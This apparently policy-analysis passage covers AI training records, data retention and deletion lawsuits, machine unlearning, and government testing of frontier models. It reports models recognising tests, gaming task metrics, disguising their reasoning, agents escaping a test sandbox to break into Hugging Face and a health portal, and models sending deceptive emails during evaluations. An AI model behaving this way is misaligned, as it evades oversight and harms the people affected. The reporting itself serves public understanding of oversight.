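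Rounding differences, which already complicate checks on recorded traffic, are a bigger problem here because they vary between types of chip and grow over many training steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method for controlling them. The developer calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded the borderline cases, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but the largest model tested had 117 million parameters, and the model in the example has more than 3,000 times as many.

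Reinforcement learning makes the records harder to assemble, because the developer would have to keep the model's practice attempts and their scores as well as the original dataset. Even a perfect proof covers only one model. The company could have secretly trained another on the medical records, so the checks on clusters would still be necessary.

None of the laws above requires step 1, although it is by far the cheapest. A hash is typically 32 bytes long. If the 15 trillion tokens came from 15 billion documents, their hashes would take up 480 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the dataset. A developer that skips this step can still open its archive to a verifier later, but the verifier will have no proof that the archive has not changed since training.

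### Theft, privacy and trade secrets

Each additional copy of a late checkpoint gives thieves another chance to steal something close to the finished model. A checkpoint from before safety training may be more dangerous if stolen than the released version, because it hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. A retention rule should therefore let developers store checkpoints encrypted and offline, with an outside party holding only the hashes. A central government archive of all developers' checkpoints would be a much more attractive target, and the tests described above don't need one.

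Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping datasets. Web text contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A legal duty can supply a purpose, but it would have to specify what the developer keeps and for how long. If the developer later deletes one person's data, the document's hash can stay in the list to show that something was removed, without showing what the document contained. A publisher with its own copy of an article could test for an exact match, but a single changed character would produce a different hash.

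Trade secrecy is more a reason to restrict access to an archive than to destroy it. A developer's data mix and filtering methods are valuable to competitors, but storing them does not disclose them. Developers may reasonably fear that a court or regulator can demand whatever records still exist. That gives a company facing copyright claims a reason to keep little, at least until a lawsuit is likely enough that it must preserve evidence. A general duty to keep records would remove the advantage that a company that fails to keep them, through carelessness or by design, now has over one that keeps good archives.

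The best balance is probably to make developers keep the hashes, source lists, filtering code and training logs for the same period as the documentation, and the dataset itself for a shorter fixed period. The drawback is that if a harm were discovered after the dataset had been deleted, investigators would have a good description of the data but could not examine it.

### How long companies keep conversations

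How long a company keeps users' conversations depends mostly on its own policy, within the limits of privacy law. Under Anthropic's consumer policy, as changed in August 2025, the company would keep conversations for up to five years if users allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If its systems flagged a conversation as violating its usage policy, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

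OpenAI's 2025 policy was to keep ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them and then erase them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. For developers using its models through a programming interface, the default was to keep data for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and some business customers could arrange for no retention. Google deleted Gemini app conversations after 18 months by default, but it could keep those that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even after the user deleted the originals.

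A short retention period protects users from leaks and police demands, but limits what a developer can investigate. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, deletes the conversation, and carries out the attack two months later, the text would be gone under a 30-day policy unless the company's monitoring had flagged it at the time. A signatory of the EU code would still have to analyze the causes of the incident, including the inputs, but only "to the best of their knowledge". Keeping all conversations longer would fill that gap, but would mean storing millions of innocent ones. Keeping only flagged conversations longer is less intrusive, but loses any that the monitoring fails to flag.

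## Duties to delete data and models, and how they clash with duties to keep them

The law may require a developer to delete what it holds, whatever its own retention policy. Copyright owners can demand the destruction of unlawful copies, individuals can demand the erasure of their personal data, and consumer protection agencies can make a company give up what it built with data it obtained by deception. These demands work fairly well for stored files but much less well for a model already trained on them. A court may also want the same files kept as evidence.

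### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and also bought printed books and scanned them. Authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased books were both fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He also ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled that summer.

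The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires Anthropic to destroy, within 30 days of final judgment, the files it downloaded from the two collections and all copies made from them. Anthropic must certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers, but it may keep the scanned books.

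The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to delete its models. One author objected and asked the court to order their deletion, but the judge overruled the objection because it went beyond the settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated works, but Anthropic stated in the agreement that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. That statement doesn't cover research models, and the destruction clause gives outsiders no way to verify the statement.

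Under the Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement at trial can order the destruction of the infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times relied on this provision to request the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles.

If the 30 days ran from the July order, Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files by August 19, 2026. But about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The files are likely evidence in those cases, and the agreement exempts anything Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. Anthropic may therefore have to keep many of the files until the new lawsuits end.

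### Erasure under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that their personal data be erased in certain cases, such as when a company processed it unlawfully. This right may extend to a model, depending on whether its weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights do not, because they store relations between fragments of words rather than records about people.

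The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that whether a model is anonymous must be decided case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about a person from it is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain that data. The developer must document why it considers the model anonymous, for example with the results of attacks that try to make the model repeat its training text.

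If a developer broke the law when training a model, an authority can order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the earlier violation does not by itself make using the model unlawful. The developer could then keep profiting from data it had no right to collect, although it could still be fined for collecting it.

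Later rulings have not settled whether a model contains personal data. In May 2025 a Cologne court let Meta train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults, who could object beforehand. In September the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for a company that can link it to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. By that reasoning, a model might count as personal data for a developer that still has the dataset but not for a customer who downloads the weights.

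In November 2025, two courts ruling a week apart in copyright cases disagreed on whether a model contains copies of its training data. London's High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store copies of the photographs used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. The Munich reasoning is closer to the Board's test, since both depend on what someone can extract from the model.

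Blocking an output is much easier than changing a model's weights. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his two sons. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

### American orders to delete models

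The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo app company, had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly with users' photos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW International had to destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order covering images from face recognition in its stores. An order that became final in January 2025 required the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historical data and any products developed from that data.

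The FTC's policy has since become more favorable to AI companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI, and in December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order concerned fake reviews, not model deletion, so its reversal is only indirect evidence of how the FTC would now treat a model built on wrongly obtained data.

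The argument for deleting models is that a company that is only fined keeps a product it could not have built lawfully. But deletion can be out of proportion to the violation. Everalbum lost models built largely from its own users' photos. If a developer unlawfully collected one million of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a large language model, an order covering any model built "in part" with them would require the developer to destroy the whole model over one token in 15 million. The companies accepted these FTC orders in settlements, so no judge had to decide whether such a result would be lawful. An order also can't recall weights that the developer has already published.

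### Why deleting a dataset leaves the model unchanged

Training adds many small adjustments to a model's starting weights:

final weights = starting weights + adjustment 1 + adjustment 2 + … + adjustment n

Deleting an article after training does not change this sum. Subtracting the article's own adjustment would not undo its effect either, because every later adjustment was calculated from weights the article had already helped change.

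The surest remedy is to train again without the article. A developer that kept checkpoints and a record of the data order can restart from the last checkpoint before the article appeared. If the documents were in random order, a single document appears on average halfway through the run, so the developer must repeat half of it. The first of nine documents appears on average a tenth of the way through, which leaves nine tenths to repeat. For the earlier example of a model that cost $50 million to train, retraining would cost an average of $25 million to delete one document and $45 million to delete nine together. A developer could afford to collect requests and apply them to its next model, but not to retrain for each one.

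How much of a text survives in a model's weights varies widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time, but very little of most other books tested. A popular book is quoted all over the web, so a model trains on parts of it many times even if the developer removes the book itself.

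### Methods for removing what a model has learned

Researchers have looked for methods, known as machine unlearning, that take less computation than retraining a model from scratch. Most of these train the finished model a little further, so that it performs badly on the unwanted material and as well as before on everything else. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on the material.

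In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is quantized after unlearning. Quantization is a routine way to save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With unlearning methods designed to protect general performance, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

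Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning too. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues attacked models from which developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, and could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more robust method. Developers first apply ordinary unlearning, then damage a copy of the model with random noise and train the copy to imitate the unlearned version. The copy learns only from the unlearned version's behavior, so most of the knowledge hidden in the old weights is lost. In small models, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. In the $50 million example, it would still cost $30 million to $40 million, if it works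 at that scale.

Removal works better when developers know before training what they may have to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered what a small model learned about biology into weights that they could later remove. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. But developers cannot know before training who will later request erasure, so they cannot mark those people's data in advance.

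These attacks require access to the weights, so they are most relevant to published models. A company that keeps its weights private can rely more on filters, but filters also fail. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. The Claude result shows that text can remain in a commercial model despite controls on its output. It does not show that Anthropic trained on a pirated copy, since the text could have come from a scanned book or from quotations online.

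The evidence supports using unlearning to make unwanted output less likely, but not treating it as proof that data has been erased. A person's address that appears on two web pages may be easier to suppress than a famous book, and the model may never have memorized the address. Under the Board's test, the developer would have to show that by trying to extract it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

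The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT was trained on millions of the paper's articles and sometimes repeats them. Users' chats could show how often that happens. But under its 30-day policy, OpenAI was erasing chats that users had deleted, including possible evidence.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those from temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" and argued that it would have to abandon "long-standing privacy norms", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* and *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June, reasoning that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process.

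That answers a complaint that OpenAI broke its terms, but not the wider privacy objection. Someone who deletes a question about an illness has nothing to do with the lawsuit and probably doesn't expect a clause in the terms to let OpenAI keep the question. The publishers had a serious problem too, because only OpenAI held the evidence. In February 2024, more than a year before the order, they had asked about the use of their articles.

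In October 2025, Wang lifted the general duty to preserve data, effective September 26. Willison (2025) notes, however, that the logs already saved would remain accessible and that OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. Ending the order therefore did not erase the chats that users had deleted over the summer.

### The dispute over 20 million logs

The parties then argued over a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In November 2025, Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that could identify users. Law360 reports that she considered this step and existing court orders enough to protect privacy. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026 (Bloomberg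 Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). In March, Wang added 88 million logs that predate OpenAI's filter against repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

In July the publishers asked the court for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting after the preservation order, and replaced millions of the logs they had chosen for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT repeated their work substantially and systematically. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy. In its August 14 reply to the court, OpenAI denied violating the order (Moreno, 2026).

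The sample now matters to the main dispute. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, so a billion chats would contain about 1,200. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 per million. This range cannot account for chats that someone deleted or replaced before the sample was drawn. The figure also excludes close paraphrases and does not show whether copying the articles for training was lawful.

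In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers in November 2025 to share their messages about training datasets the company had deleted, Law360 reports. A later Law360 summary identifies the material as pirated books. OpenAI has had to defend this deletion, even though Anthropic had to promise to destroy its own pirated books. The cases differ mostly in timing and supervision, since Anthropic's deletion was part of a settlement that a judge approved, while OpenAI deleted its files before the authors could examine them.

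On the main question of fair use, the Trump administration told Stein in September 2026 that AI training is "extraordinarily" transformative, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Rijo (2026) reported on November 2 in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling without a full trial. Stein gave the news publishers until November 25 to seek such a ruling on ChatGPT's outputs as well, and the last reply is due on December 18, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

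### Ways to reconcile keeping and deleting

A developer could encrypt the disputed records, delete its own readable copies and leave the only key with a neutral custodian, who would release it only on a court's order. Neither could read the records alone, and the developer could not use them for more training. Once the case ended, the custodian would destroy the key, making every encrypted copy unreadable. Until then, users' chats would not really be deleted, since a later court order could expose them.

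Leaving data with the developer is cheaper but requires trusting it. In 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. It then let the publishers inspect the data on OpenAI's laptops in a controlled room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI was able to search the data all along. De-identification can make data less useful as evidence. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers say that billions of redactions obscured newspapers' names and bylines, which were some of what they needed to search for.

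The developer could keep cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, in place of some of the content. It would hash every run of, say, 50 words in a chat and then delete the chat. A publisher could hash its articles the same way and look for matches. This would find verbatim copying without revealing the rest of the conversation, but it would miss paraphrases and lose the prompt that led to the copying. Hashes of very short texts are also unsafe, because anyone with a graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in under a minute and see which one matches. A secret key held by the custodian would prevent that.

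A random sample can replace a complete archive for measuring how often something happens. At OpenAI's rate of 1.2 verbatim outputs per million, a sample of 2.5 million chats would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 20 million would measure the rate to within about 50%. If a neutral expert had drawn such a sample when the lawsuit began, OpenAI could have gone on deleting nearly everything else. A sample is little help in investigating one user's attack or finding one person's data, because it probably doesn't include the relevant chat.

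If records are kept only for a fixed time, evidence of harms discovered later is lost. A company can also delay until that time runs out, so the period should stop running once someone files a claim.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A separate exemption covers legal obligations, but only those under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American preservation order does not qualify for it directly. Copyright owners have brought dozens of lawsuits against AI companies, and a developer could cite one of them under the claims exemption to keep almost anything. A court can prevent this by requiring the company to name the claim, the records it needs and a date for reviewing whether it still needs them.

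## What outside testers can see of the development pipeline

In the United States and Britain, government testers and private evaluators mostly get access to a developer's model and records by agreement with the developer. What they can find out depends on how much the developer shows them and how early.

### From prompts to company documents

At the lowest level of access, a tester, like a customer, can only send prompts and read the answers. This is enough to measure many abilities and test how easily someone can talk the model out of a refusal. It can also expose flaws in a finished product. OpenAI has worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on safeguards against biological misuse and on product security. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user,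 and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Prompting a model is a poor way to find rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous ones.

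The next level of access adds internal signals, above all the full reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Customers often see only a summary of this text. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the full reasoning, and METR found passages in which the model worked out that it was being tested. The answers alone might not have shown this. Access to signals inside the network also allows experiments that can't be run with prompts alone. For example, Anthropic's own researchers suppressed the signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompany recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

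Testers also need to see how a model reached its result. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A tester who saw only the final answers could not choose between these two figures.

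Reasoning text is good evidence only if the model can't easily disguise it. OpenAI measures how often a model succeeds in shaping its reasoning when told to. In long stretches of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor, so the rate is still low but has roughly tripled.

A tester who has the weights can change the model and see what happens. Che, Casper and colleagues needed this kind of access to show that a few steps of fine-tuning bring back knowledge that developers thought they had removed. A tester can learn part of this from a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers often give CAISI such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Testers don't need a developer's permission if it has published the weights. CAISI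 has tested models from China's DeepSeek and published the security weaknesses it found.

Testing a model can't answer some questions about the company that developed it. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Australian officials disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI apologized for the access and for notifying the government late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). An outsider could have learned of the break-in earlier from the company's logs or staff. Documents and interviews can also show which tests a developer ran and which it skipped. But both give the company's own account, so an evaluator who can also test the model is much better placed to catch mistakes in that account.

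### When testers get in

Testing checkpoints during training could show when a dangerous ability first appears, but the results are provisional because later training usually makes the model more capable. In August 2026 the White House instead encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government then tests nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer has little time to change it.

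Testing before internal use would address risks that a review just before release can't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had escaped a sealed test system and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell 2026). OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble with their assigned tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They then shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. This happened inside the company's own pipeline, so an outside tester who arrived a few weeks before release would have been too late to prevent it.

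Most government testing happens shortly before release. At that point testers can check whether the safeguards hold, and operators of important systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. Testers have little time. METR, for example, had about four weeks with GPT-5.

After release, many more testers can take part, and they can study how people really use the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still repair a flaw found at this stage, but one that has published them can only warn people.

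### Testing by agreement

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and got its present name in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements from 2024, renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and let specialists from other agencies take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

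Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). No statute establishes the center, so an administration can reshape it at will. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking that the center be allowed to publish as much as possible, arguing that open results help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

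In Britain, AISI also depends on developers' consent. Its tests can be extensive, but they carry risks. Nolan reports that in cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the institute gave models internet access and switched off key safety classifiers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute might never have seen this behavior with the classifiers on and no internet access, but the people who received the emails had not agreed to be part of a test.

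In September AISI lost early access to some models, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on September 1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch. The policy may therefore allow other governments access before release, but only after the US government has tested the model.

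### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump gave the US government's early access a formal basis in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, which deals with new models, gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure.

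The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no compute threshold or revenue test. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at helping to design a biological virus but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks.

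Under the procedure, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. Partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government's access could begin more than 30 days before the public release.

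The order doesn't define "access". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists several possibilities, from using the model through the company's own service to running a version inside a government system. The developer can insist on conditions for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The order gives no criteria for that choice beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

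The last clause of section 3 says that the section may not be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Another provision says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took 45 days.

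Developers can choose whether to take part, but the NSA may be able to designate a model without their consent. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right that developers can't contest the designation, since the order provides no appeal. But the NSA needs some access to a model to test it, so if a developer declines to cooperate, the agency may have to wait until the model is on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusals among the possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short.

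### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and went over it with invited companies on August 4. The White House decided not to publish it and planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings.

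Reportedly, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. During it, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which the order does not mention. But the effect would be modest, because staff may have used earlier versions for months before the company submits a nearly finished model.

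The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer could therefore release an open model with strong hacking abilities without a review, even though this is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The exclusion mainly affects American developers, because Chinese developers of open models would probably not have joined a voluntary American program. Some American developers are unhappy because customers may prefer models that look government-approved. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including open models.

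Outsiders can see little of how the government has used the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. The September request about British testers is better evidence that the government now expects to see new models first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

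A case from before the framework shows how a voluntary request can work. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly say no two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. The center is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI has not said what it would have done otherwise, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that the company would have preferred the open launch.

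### Vetted partners and independent researchers

Anthropic introduced restricted partner access on a large scale with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organizations instead of releasing it publicly, and on June 2 expanded the group to about 200. This early access is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have a similar tool. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organizations at first. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*.

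Partner access is a weak substitute for independent testing. Partners get the model mainly to use it, and although they may learn a lot about its strengths, their job isn't to look for deception or check the developer's safety claims. A bank that finds a security flaw in its own software also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

It is also valuable, so whoever chooses the partners gains power. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", teiss reports. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly favor one political party or a company in which the president's family has invested. The Center gives no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make favoritism very hard for rejected applicants to prove.

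The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it decides which models are covered, may receive them early and wants to use them. It already uses versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Defense One. Wanting to keep a powerful hacking tool may change how a tester judges its risks.

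Independent researchers have the least access. They can study published weights freely, but they can usually use closed models only through an ordinary account, which the developer can suspend. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the rules for access to frontier models as fragmented and set ad hoc by the developers. Researchers outside the partner group could not check Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity.

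Companies that sign the European Commission's code of practice commit, with some exceptions, to giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable marketed models with systemic risk. That access includes the reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safeguards, if available. The companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules. Because the access commitment covers only marketed models, it doesn't let researchers into the development pipeline before release.

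American companies have promised some outside checks in a separate voluntary accord with the administration. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because each company would choose its own auditor, the terms governing what the auditor can see and publish are especially important.

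### Who can refuse

None of these American and British arrangements gives the outsider a legal right to demand access, as some laws elsewhere do.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse access | Who can end or limit it later |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer | Developer; the White House can also limit CAISI's work |
| AISI agreements | Developer | Developer, sometimes at the White House's request |
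| June 2 order | Developer, but it cannot refuse the "covered" label | Developer; the order has no penalty for leaving |
| Vetted partners | Developer, with government influence on the choice | Developer, or the Commerce Department through export controls |
| Ordinary research account | Developer | Developer |
| Published weights | Nobody | Nobody |

Even the government can lose access to a model it relies on. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

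### How widely to open access

The security argument for limiting the number of testers is that each additional one could leak information. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. AISI's July tests show that a tester can also cause harm by accident. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in the software that hospitals and power companies use, it is sensible to give defenders a head start of a few weeks. The White House defends its request about British testers by saying that it wants to secure US systems before partners get the models.

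These are good arguments for guarding the weights and delaying general release, but weaker ones for keeping the rules secret. An attacker gains little from knowing how the government chooses trusted partners, and a developer can't tell whether its next model is covered without knowing what counts as state-of-the-art. Secrecy also favors the companies that already know the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

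The main argument for adding testers is that they catch errors. Under the order, the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so a badly designed benchmark could go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would still make the final decisions. The extra step would use up scarce time in a 30-day review, but the assessors could check the benchmark before any model arrives.

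Leaving out AISI also hurts the United States, because CAISI is short of staff and computing power and AISI is one of the best-resourced government testers in the world. Developers could reduce the risk of theft by letting testers work on the developers' own servers, with access to full reasoning text and reduced safeguards but no copy of the weights. Testers would still have to trust the developer to show them the right model, though a hash of the weights could help confirm this.

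## Rights to audit, inspect and investigate developers

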